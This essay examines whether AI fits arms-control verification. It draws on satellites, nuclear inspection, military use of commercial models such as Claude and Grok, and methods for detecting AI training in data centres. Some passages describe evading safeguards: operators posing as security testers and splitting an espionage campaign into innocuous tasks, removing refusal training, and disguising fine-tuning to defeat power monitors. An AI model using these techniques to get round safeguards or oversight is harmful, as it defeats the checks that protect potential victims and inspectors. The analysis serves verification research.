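Early satellites could do so little that observers could often tell from their orbits what they were for. A spy satellite usually had to fly over the poles, so that the Earth turned beneath it and brought new territory into view. It also had to point its camera more steadily than a scientific capsule had to point its instruments. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that anyone who studied the Soviet announcements of new satellites could usually work out each one's type.

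The superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for inspection, because US officials believed their own intelligence would detect any violation that mattered. Vaynman and Volpe count this as strong support for their theory. But those officials also had little reason to expect cheating, since ballistic missiles were a cheaper and better way to deliver a warhead, and they did not want to give Moscow an argument for inspecting American spy satellites. The treaty might have looked much the same even if the purposes of satellites had been somewhat harder to identify.

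As spacecraft became more capable during the 1970s, it became harder to tell whether they were meant for civilian or military use. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets feared that the US Space Shuttle, which Americans saw as plainly civilian, could attack satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The CIA expected the Soviet space station Mir to provide cover for research on anti-satellite weapons.

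The American and Soviet governments both saw the danger of an arms race in anti-satellite weapons and opened talks in 1978. The Soviets repeatedly asked to put the Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they could reveal too much about American military and civilian uses of space. A last round of talks, from 1987 to 1989, also failed.

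The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons had stalled by the time Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, with highly intrusive inspections, but still made no progress on satellites. These comparisons hold the governments and the years roughly constant, so they are some of the best evidence that the technology itself mattered. Politics may also have mattered, since relations between the superpowers were getting worse in 1979 and Washington may have wanted to keep the option of using anti-satellite weapons. The United States successfully tested one in 1985, and a government that does not want a ban has a good reason to call it unverifiable.

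### Nuclear plants were hard to read but possible to inspect

Nuclear technology scores badly on all four attributes of distinguishability, yet states have let inspectors into their plants for decades. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a fast chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, but the same plant can keep enriching the uranium until it is suitable for a bomb. The CIA noted in 1957 that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme.

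Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, but they may still enrich uranium and separate plutonium if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect. According to a 1965 American assessment, inspectors at one type of enrichment plant would watch the perimeter and measure the electricity and uranium going in and the product and waste coming out. If enough uranium went missing, they would measure less of it coming out than going in.

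Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most of what armies and economies use. An inspector who examines every pipe in an enrichment plant learns very little about the country's tanks or airfields. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but raised no wider military concern. They also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

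The treaty succeeded partly because of isolation and partly because both superpowers wanted it and pressed other states to join. Inspection also had limits. India, which stayed outside the treaty, took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a supposedly civilian reactor. Inspectors are also much better at checking what a declared plant is doing than at finding an undeclared one. Iraq, which had joined the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only in the early 1990s, and the IAEA then sought wider powers.

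Inspections also check what a state is doing now. In 1968 the State Department observed that the countries with the most advanced peaceful nuclear programmes would be the nearest to a bomb. A government with no plan to build a bomb could pass every inspection and still leave its successor able to build one quickly.

### Why readability changes

Military rockets became easier to tell from civilian ones when armed forces needed something that civilian users did not. With satellites, the distinction became harder to make because civilian craft gained abilities that armed forces would also want. Military and civilian drones also became harder to tell apart. Hardly anyone but armed forces and intelligence services flew drones until 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Soon afterwards the same drone, with a few modifications, could help with disaster relief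 or drop munitions. In all three cases, the change was mainly a by-product of what users wanted the technology to do.

A new manufacturing method can make a state's activities harder or easier to read. Inspectors can learn less about what a workshop makes if it 3D-prints nuclear reactor parts than if it is full of specialised casting moulds. But printers work from digital files and can record what they make. If a state opened those records to inspectors, its nuclear programme could become easier to read than before.

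The signs that distinguish a missile from a satellite rocket can also stop working. For decades a mobile launcher meant a missile, because nobody launched satellites from one. China and Iran now do, and in 2022 Iran tested a satellite rocket with solid fuel, which is more typical of missiles. Observers can still tell the launches apart, but an analyst who relied only on the signs from 1971 would be more likely to mistake one for the other.

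### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. They think military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any clue to their purpose deep in the code. They also expect AI to spread through so many weapons and products that states will refuse to let rivals examine it. They suggest limiting how states use AI rather than what AI they possess.

The forecast may well be right, but the dataset cannot confirm it because its rules would exclude AI. The dataset covers only weapons and weapon platforms, and leaves out components, technologies that enable or enhance weapons, support and logistics, and means of production. A general-purpose model would fit several of these excluded groups. For information technology, Vaynman and Volpe include malware and other tools for attacking networks, but not computers in general. By the same rule, they would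 count an AI-guided armed drone as a drone without counting the model inside it.

They exclude technologies like electricity and railways for a good reason. States have had little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of a treaty is not evidence that verification is difficult. In an appendix, they quickly score twelve examples of the excluded technologies. All twelve are highly integrated, and ten also have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Those ten include semiconductors and high-performance computers, which make up much of an AI data centre. Adding them would have tripled the number of cases in the dead zone and made the theory look stronger.

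The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American policy institute that opposes AI arms control, also calls it a category error to class AI as a weapon. Its reason is that AI is a general-purpose enabling capability, which inspectors cannot count and cap like missiles. If that is correct, it is an argument against treaties modelled on SALT, and equally against treating the failure of the anti-satellite talks as proof of what will happen with AI.

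A closer precedent may be the disarmament of Germany after the First World War, which Vaynman and Volpe discuss in their appendix. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production, so Allied inspectors had to distinguish machinery for general use from machinery intended especially for war material. Germany had about 7,000 factories to check, and many of the machines could do both kinds of work, which made it very hard to tell what they were for. One firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development. The inspectors left much of the machinery in place and relied on repeated surprise visits, which Germany accepted only because it had lost the war.

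Even if AI belongs in the dead zone, that would not settle whether states can agree to limit it. Vaynman and Volpe estimate the effect of technology with all else equal, but other factors, such as the balance of power, could be decisive for AI. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint. Talks on AI could therefore fail even if it were easy to tell what every model was for. They could also succeed if both sides were frightened enough to accept weak verification, as states did with biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's claim that information problems will doom cooperation on AI is stronger than an all-else-equal argument can support.

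Scoring each technology as either high or low is also difficult because a technology can be easy to recognise by one attribute and hard by another. Civilian and military satellites were physically similar before 1970, but Vaynman and Volpe still scored them as easy to tell apart because their orbits and other features outweighed the resemblance. Drones after 2006 got a low score, although the most advanced military ones remained easy to recognise. A single score for AI would have to cover everything from a missile's guidance system to an algorithm, which Hickey placed at opposite ends of the scale.

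It would also hide whether armed forces have to deploy AI in ways that civilians do not. Such differences in deployment can matter more than how similar the technologies are. In 1971, American analysts recognised Soviet missiles largely by where the Soviets kept them, even though much of the engineering was the same as in a space launcher.

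## Do the same models, chips and people serve commerce, science and war?

In the conflict between the United States and Iran, people on both sides have used Claude, a commercial AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to look for targets. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, noted that the model can also draft a marketing email or suggest a quick dinner recipe. American forces used it on classified satellite and surveillance data. According to National Herald's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases*, an Iran-linked account worked from public material such as the captions of military photographs. The two sides had very little in common besides the model, so it matters which parts of a military AI system come from the civilian world and which an army has to add.

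### The GPT dilemma

Hickey calls the underlying problem the GPT dilemma. GPT is economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology, such as electricity. General-purpose AI models could greatly raise civilian productivity, but they also strengthen armed forces, so a state that wants only the economic gains still builds something its rivals have reason to fear.

Hickey looks for clues to military use at four points: the inputs, the capabilities of the trained model, the system that developers build around it, and how people deploy that system. The inputs reveal little, because computers that run climate models can also run simulations for military planners. A more capable model is harder to classify, since long-term planning is useful to a business as well as a general. Military use is easier to identify when somebody connects the model to military hardware or specialises it for a task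 that civilians don't have.

Hickey gives no prices for turning civilian inputs to military use, so the costs below are only relative.

| Input | What civilian and military users share | What military use adds | Time and cost of the addition | Hickey's rating of distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The same processors in data centres | Durable, secure chips for the field, but little for analysis or research | Low in a data centre, higher in a weapon | Low to medium |
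| Algorithms | Widely known principles and each company's secrets | Almost nothing | Close to zero | Very low |
| Training data | Vast general datasets, partly from the internet | Almost nothing | Close to zero | Low |
| Model weights | The finished model | The owner's permission, a published copy or a stolen one | Low once the files are in hand | Very low, as part of algorithms |
| Fine-tuning data | The method of fine-tuning | Labelled military examples, such as sensor data | Much cheaper than training, but good examples may be slow to collect | Low, though more revealing than training data |
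| Engineers | Programming and research skills | Knowledge of weapons, and willingness to work on them | Varies widely | Not rated separately |
| Military hardware | Some components | Sensors, weapons, testing and trained crews | High, often years | High |

### Chips and model weights

In 2024 Hickey expected the type of chip to offer some guidance about a state's intent. Armed forces in the field often care more about durability, security and reliability than about speed, so he thought they would probably run even general-purpose models on older kinds of chip. That reasoning still makes sense for a missile or a small drone, but it no longer describes military planning.

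The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reported on an environmental lawsuit over the gas turbines at a data centre owned by Musk's company xAI. The US Justice Department argued that cutting the power would harm AI that "supports the Department of War's military operations". The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, testified that Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, was already using xAI's model, Grok. xAI, which became part of Musk's space company SpaceX in February 2026, owns the chips in Memphis under the name SpaceXAI. An analyst in Beijing could learn about this military use from the lawsuit, but not from satellite images.

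Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and together they make up the model. Hickey points out that they fit into relatively small files, which someone could copy or steal without being easily detected. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can adapt the model. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) describes several ways to do this. A user can fine-tune the model for a new task, replace some of its modules, or distil it, which means training a smaller model to reproduce what the larger one does. The smaller model may then run on a device in the field. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

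When Hickey wrote, every company producing frontier models was American, and he thought their rules would put some limit on military use. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since published the weights of strong models, which a military laboratory can run on its own computers without asking anyone. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink warn in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025) that open releases could affect how countries compete in military AI. They also note that some models take more computing power to repurpose than others, so a published model is not equally useful for every military task.

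### Data and engineers

An observer who could inspect a model's data would learn more about its users from the fine-tuning data than from the training data, which is usually too broad to reveal much. The data behind small specialised models is also revealing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a freelance team with ties to a Russian university that used Claude to write software for attack drones. The team trained an image classifier on combat footage scraped from Ukraine, sorted its targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian systems on an allow-list.

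Hardly any civilian project would need those labels, so they are extremely strong evidence of military use. But they were easy to hide, and the footage cost the team little to collect. The people were even harder to classify than the data. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and found only ordinary freelance programming in eight of them.

Scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. In May 2026 Anthropic's safety software blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade immunity. Such research could lead to better vaccines or a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

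The company compared such cases with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A foreign intelligence service could have interviewed many of them, received honest answers and still misread the programme.

Engineers can also refuse military work. The Express Tribune reported that more than 600 Google employees demanded that the company not provide AI to the military for classified operations. Two countries with equally good engineers may therefore differ in how quickly they can turn civilian AI to military use, and an observer who only counted the engineers would miss this difference.

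### Commercial models in war

Palantir, an American data analytics company, developed the Maven Smart System, which helps US commanders choose targets. Soha's *Quân đội Mỹ sử dụng Claude AI trong chiến dịch Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of Washington Post reporting, dates Claude's integration into Maven to late 2024. By the time the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, much of the US military was using Maven with Claude daily, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). During planning for the attack, the combined system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. They had also used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

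It is unclear how much of this Claude did. In The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026), Olson asks whether it flagged places to strike or estimated casualties, and complains that nobody has disclosed this or is required to. Grok's role is less clear than the Express Tribune's headline suggests. According to testimony the newspaper quotes, Grok was in Maven by June and Maven helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but the testimony does not show that Grok helped choose any of them.

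An Iranian analyst could have known before the attack that the US military used Claude, because Anthropic's partnership with Palantir was public. But this was poor evidence that an attack was coming, since a peaceful military would want the same help. The last public sign was misleading. Hours before the bombing, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But the agencies had six months to remove it, and the military kept using it in the war.

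American analysts would have had even less warning of what the Iran-linked account was doing. In *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says*, Ceder (2026) describes how the account's user compiled handbooks for identifying and tracking US naval forces. The handbooks drew on the names of service members, the identifying codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, and tools for searching commercial satellite images. Anthropic could not tell whether Iran had used the results in any military operation. An American company was supplying the model over the internet, so looking for new data centres in Iran by satellite would not have helped the analysts.

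A Chinese case shows more detailed preparation for war. Anthropic found that a defence researcher with links to the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and suppressing air defences. The software estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked targets and assigned jamming flights to them. Partway through the software's 12 versions, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and missile batteries.

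This is strong evidence of military use. It also suggests which war the researcher had in mind, though military institutes often study wars that their governments have not decided to fight. Outsiders could hardly have known about the project beforehand, and even Anthropic saw only part of it. The researcher also connected the software to another model, which Anthropic did not name, running on an internal network. If the researcher had done everything with an open-weight model on that network, Anthropic would have had no Claude account to find. The military work that Anthropic detects may therefore be a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

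### What an army has to add

There is a serious argument that none of this makes a strong general-purpose model a military capability, because an army also needs what economists call complementary assets, the other things an owner needs to get much value from an invention. These include sensors to find targets, weapons to hit them and labelled data from real operations. The army also needs small systems that keep working when the enemy jams the network, and commanders and crews who know how to use them. Hickey adds the costs of research, testing, retraining staff and making a model work with older defence systems.

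Maven supports this argument. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the system draws on classified satellite and surveillance data and recommends weapons based on how many are in stock and how they have performed against similar targets. The Iran-linked account had the same family of models but no comparable information, and a list of targets would have been little use without missiles that could reach them.

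People are part of the system too. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, warned that AI makes mistakes and that humans need to check its output when lives are at stake. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) also says that AI does not reduce the need for human judgement. An army with a thousand proposed targets and few people to check them might make mistakes faster.

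The Pentagon's change of supplier also suggests that the model was one of the easier parts to replace. Grok was in use in Maven less than four months after the government dropped Anthropic, while a new satellite network or stock of guided weapons would have taken much longer to build. But a model can be easy to replace and still be important. The Decoder reports that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it.

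### Cyber operations, drones and air defence

How much an army has to add depends on the task, and cyber operations need the least. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

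The human operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

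The operators relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security-testing tools and needed no new sensors or weapons. Most of their own development work went into connecting these tools to Claude. They still had to check Claude's work, because some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work. The estimates of Claude's share of the work are Anthropic's own, but even if Claude did only half, the operators would have had little to build that an outsider could see.

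Nobody outside the group could reasonably have known about the campaign in advance. The requests Anthropic first received resembled defensive testing, and it detected the attack only because the activity went on for so long. By September 2026, the company was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working. It also thought technical sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an attack. A skilled operation used to suggest a state with trained staff, so investigators may have lost one of their better clues.

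Domestic surveillance can also require little more than the data a government can collect. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a system that one consultant for Mali's national security authorities built with Claude.

A small drone has limited space and power for computing, and it can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so Hickey expected drones to use different models from the ones that frontier companies sell. The Russian freelancers got around part of this problem by using Claude to help write software, which meant that Claude itself didn't have to run on the drone. The software was for guiding a drone to its target, locating enemy drone operators and detecting sounds, and they tested some of it on real circuit boards. They started in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had disrupted the work by the end of August.

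This weakens Hickey's distinction between military and commercial models, since a general-purpose model can help to build the specialised ones. But a general-purpose model does not provide airframes, explosives, factories or flight tests. A Russian espionage group described in the same Anthropic report stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the drone's parts and suppliers. States would have less reason to steal drone designs if they could get everything they needed from a general-purpose model.

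In air defence, a model may be able to predict a missile's path, but stopping the missile takes radars, launchers and interceptors with a limited range. Hickey's example is the American Aegis system, which can defend against short-range and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. By his account, Vladimir Putin supported an Aegis deployment in 2009 because it would not be very effective against Russian missiles. The system's limits helped Washington show that it was concerned about Iran. A more general model might learn to track longer-range missiles too, but the interceptors' range would still be limited, so an observer could still learn something about the state's intent from them.

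AI may even make such hardware easier to assess. A three-person team based in China used Claude to search more than a dozen databases for information about American microwave weapons and the companies that supply their parts. Hickey expects models to help analysts find patterns in satellite images and sensor data, but also to make false information easier to produce, and he does not know which effect will be larger.

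He describes the link between civilian and military progress as a conversion rate, the percentage gain in military capability divided by the percentage gain in civilian capability that led to it. If a 10 per cent improvement in civilian models led to a 9 per cent improvement in military capability, the rate would be 0.9, and civilian and military progress would be hard to tell apart. In 2024 he judged the rate to be low because armed forces had hardly integrated these models. That judgment is now out of date for planning strikes, given Maven, and for cyber operations, given the espionage campaign, but it still looks about right for intercepting missiles. A single rate would hide these differences, and nobody has a common unit for measuring civilian and military capability.

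The rate also depends on what a state already owns. A country without satellites or guided weapons gains little from a better targeting model until it acquires them, and its rivals can often watch it do so. The United States already had both, so adding Claude to Maven required nothing that a rival could photograph. Other states therefore get much better warning of a new military power than of an established one that is becoming more capable.

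## Can data centres and model releases show what AI is for?

Adding Claude to Maven gave a rival nothing to photograph, but a model like Claude needs large data centres, which are easy to spot. An observer would want to know three things about such a site, each harder to learn than the last: whether it holds a large cluster of AI chips, whether the chips are training models or serving them to users, and whether the work is civilian or military.

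### Is there a large cluster?

The equipment around an AI data centre distinguishes it from a warehouse or factory when seen from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. When Epoch AI's researchers knew only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land. They recognised the site because its buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

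Cooling equipment also indicates the size of a site, since nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. On one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies almost exactly the same figure. The method can also produce large errors. The researchers first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

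Free, frequent satellite images show when builders clear land for a data centre and when they put on the roof. In the United States, permits often reveal how many generators a company plans to install. Other countries publish less, and in China the substation is often inside a building, hidden from satellites. Most of the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks are American. An analyst in Beijing can therefore probably learn more about American data centres from public documents than one in Washington can learn about Chinese ones.

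Small data centres are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That threshold rests on a single test, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A 1-megawatt site has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records don't reliably identify data centres either, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load.

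Researchers disagree about whether satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it unlikely, though they expect infrared images to show whether a site is in use. Epoch AI is more hopeful because a modern cabinet of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary one, and needs heavier cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI's view seems right for the newest large sites, but a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

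Chip sales data help analysts estimate national totals. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and could attribute another 1.12 million only to China. Ownership does not reveal which building the chips are in. Epoch AI estimates that by December 2026 its directory covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

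The largest data centres can usually be found, often a year or more before they open. But an army that only runs a finished model may need far fewer chips than a company training a new one, so the sites most likely to be purely military may be among the hardest to find.

### Training or serving users?

When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate for a moment, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, which gives the site's electricity use a steady rhythm. When a model serves users, requests arrive irregularly and the rhythm mostly disappears. Researchers have tried several ways to detect the difference.

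Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. The data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. An operator could falsify such readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip.

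Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current only for work the operator had declared, then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, moved the sensor to the power supply of a whole site, but tested it only on simulated data.

| Study | Measurement | Result | Result against disguised training | Access needed |
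|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine kinds of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% on the hardest cases | Tamper-proof reports from the chips |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Physical access to each chip monitored |
| Kimpson | The same type of probe, compared with recordings of declared work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second samples, across five disguises | The operator's declaration, and time on its hardware to record the declared work |
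| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power meter for a whole site | At least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs within a day for the best disguise | A sealed meter on the site's supply |

These figures are impressive, but every method needs the operator's cooperation or covert access to the site. Even the site meter has to take readings at least twice a second. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter that averaged power over one second, it detected only about a third of training runs, so an electricity bill would be useless.

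Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, found that the hardest disguise to catch used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and changes only a small part of a model. The operator scatters brief training steps among ordinary requests from users. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the four disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. A company training a frontier model could hardly accept that delay, but an army adapting a finished model might not mind, because the whole job is small. The detection methods are therefore weakest on the kind of training that converts a civilian model to military use with the least compute.

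Kimpson's method has a different weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the declared work, the detector learns to accept training. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings used to set the alarm level was enough to stop the detector from raising any alarm about one form of hidden training.

Network equipment could also provide evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking measurements at network switches as well as at the chips. Fast connections make a site better suited to training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But the cables are indoors, where they are hard to see from outside, and a very large model may also need fast connections when it serves users.

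*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may come to look more alike, which would make classifiers that tell them apart less reliable. Models are also gaining more of their ability from computation at the time of use, so knowing that a site was not training a model would be less reassuring.

### Civilian or military?

None of these classifiers has a category for military work. Gargiulo and Kulp's categories are training, inference and non-AI computing. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether a model is ranking advertisements or targets for bombing, and its power use depends on the size of the model and the number of requests. A more sensitive power meter would measure the arithmetic more precisely but would not show its purpose.

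If the simulated meter sounds an alarm 96 per cent of the time when a site is training models and 1 per cent of the time when it is not, the alarm's likelihood ratio for training is 96. Its likelihood ratio for military use would be close to 1, because both companies and armies train models.

It may be possible to answer the third question, but only from the content of the work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from how a model passed each request among its specialised parts. A sensor with that kind of access might one day show that somebody was asking about radar sites. It would also be an espionage device, so no government would knowingly let a rival install one.

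Less intrusive monitoring can still reveal too much else, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe described. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that an inspector who checked how a cluster's chips were connected and used could learn which sites support national security work and how quickly the state could mobilise its compute.

An implausible cover story can sometimes suggest that a data centre has a hidden purpose. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it could be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to be spending $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. This resembles Jervis's example of a transport link with no commercial value, but a language model is a believable explanation for a data centre of almost any size.

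### Remote sites, guards and bunkers

Access to electricity can explain why a company would build a data centre in Inner Mongolia, far from most of its likely users, even though the location might look chosen to hide it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may need ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Users would hardly notice the distance, so companies build where they can get enough power.

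Guards and other security measures reveal little about whether a data centre is civilian or military. Model weights are easy to copy, so a company has to protect them from criminals, competitors and foreign spies. Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard in data centres. Thousands of people from several firms may help build one large site, and Epoch AI observes that vetting them all is hard. A company that took the threat of foreign spies seriously would want fences, background checks and locked server rooms, just as an army would. An observer might learn more from the absence of guards, since an army would be unlikely to leave a secret site unprotected.

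A data centre built under a mountain would suggest that its owner feared bombs, because burial makes construction and cooling harder, and a fence keeps out most thieves more cheaply. As with missile silos, this would be fair evidence that the state considered the site important in a war, but poor evidence that it meant to start one.

Isolation from the internet is harder to interpret. A company may disconnect a training cluster to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, and training needs little outside contact. A site that serves models to the public has to stay connected. If an observer somehow learned that a large site was serving models all day with no internet connection, its users would have to be on a private network. They might be soldiers or intelligence officers, but they could also be the company's own engineers.

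Most of these signs do badly on the three tests of evidence, hiding and timing. The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has measured the likelihood ratios.

| Sign | Evidence of military use | Evidence of hostile intent | Hard to hide or fake? | Early enough to give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large site with power and cooling | Very weak | Almost none | Yes, above about 10 megawatts | Yes, often by a year or more |
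| Large chip purchases | Very weak if a company is buying | Almost none | Partly, since many chips have no known owner | Yes, usually by months |
| Rhythm of training | Very weak | Almost none | Costly to disguise for a large run, cheap for a small one | Yes for a new model, hardly for a quick fine-tune |
| Remote site, guards and cameras | Very weak | Almost none | No, any owner can add them | Yes |
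| Buried halls | Moderate | Weak, because fear of attack explains them too | Fairly, because of the digging | Yes |
| Serving models with no outside connection | Moderate | Weak | No, outsiders can rarely check | No, the system is already in use |

Knowing who uses the chips would often be better evidence than any of these, but the public record does not establish this at Ulanqab or at some other sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists even Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory, as only a speculative user of a Google site.

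### Who gets the model?

A developer with a finished model can publish its weights, sell access to the public or limit access to selected users. If it publishes the weights, rivals can test and use the model. A state that published weights while planning an attack would give its victim the same tool, so a state with no such plan is slightly more likely to publish. But publication is very weak evidence that a state plans no attack, because the state may be keeping a better model for itself.

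Selling access also lets rivals test a model, but the seller can cut them off and may be able to see what they type. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper, the Chinese government worries about Chinese users entering sensitive information into foreign AI systems. Even an ordinary commercial product can therefore look like a means of espionage.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. Both companies presented the restrictions as a safety measure. That makes sense, because criminals would want such models too and defenders need time to fix their software.

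A government whose own companies were not among the selected users could see the same decision differently. The chosen organisations could fix their systems first, and any that wanted to attack would have a tool that its targets lacked, both of which a state preparing for cyber war would want.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article that September in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not name Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release ten days earlier. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) described Chen's concern as the risk to Chinese infrastructure.

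Chen pointed to what the two models could do and did not claim that anyone had used either against China. Their capabilities are a reasonable basis for protecting power stations, but not for concluding that the United States plans to attack them. He also cited the role of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran, which is better evidence of military use.

According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, he also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to impose technology controls and build "closed-source ecosystems". He was speaking about leading AI countries in general, but an official who believed this could easily see the restrictions on Mythos as an attempt to keep an advantage.

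The article may not reveal exactly what Beijing believes. Chen runs an intelligence service, which gains importance when threats grow, and the first danger he listed was to China's political system. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) emphasised his call for new controls at home. The article also appeared less than two weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Still, Chen's ministry would have to respond to an American cyber attack, and he publicly named two commercial models as a danger.

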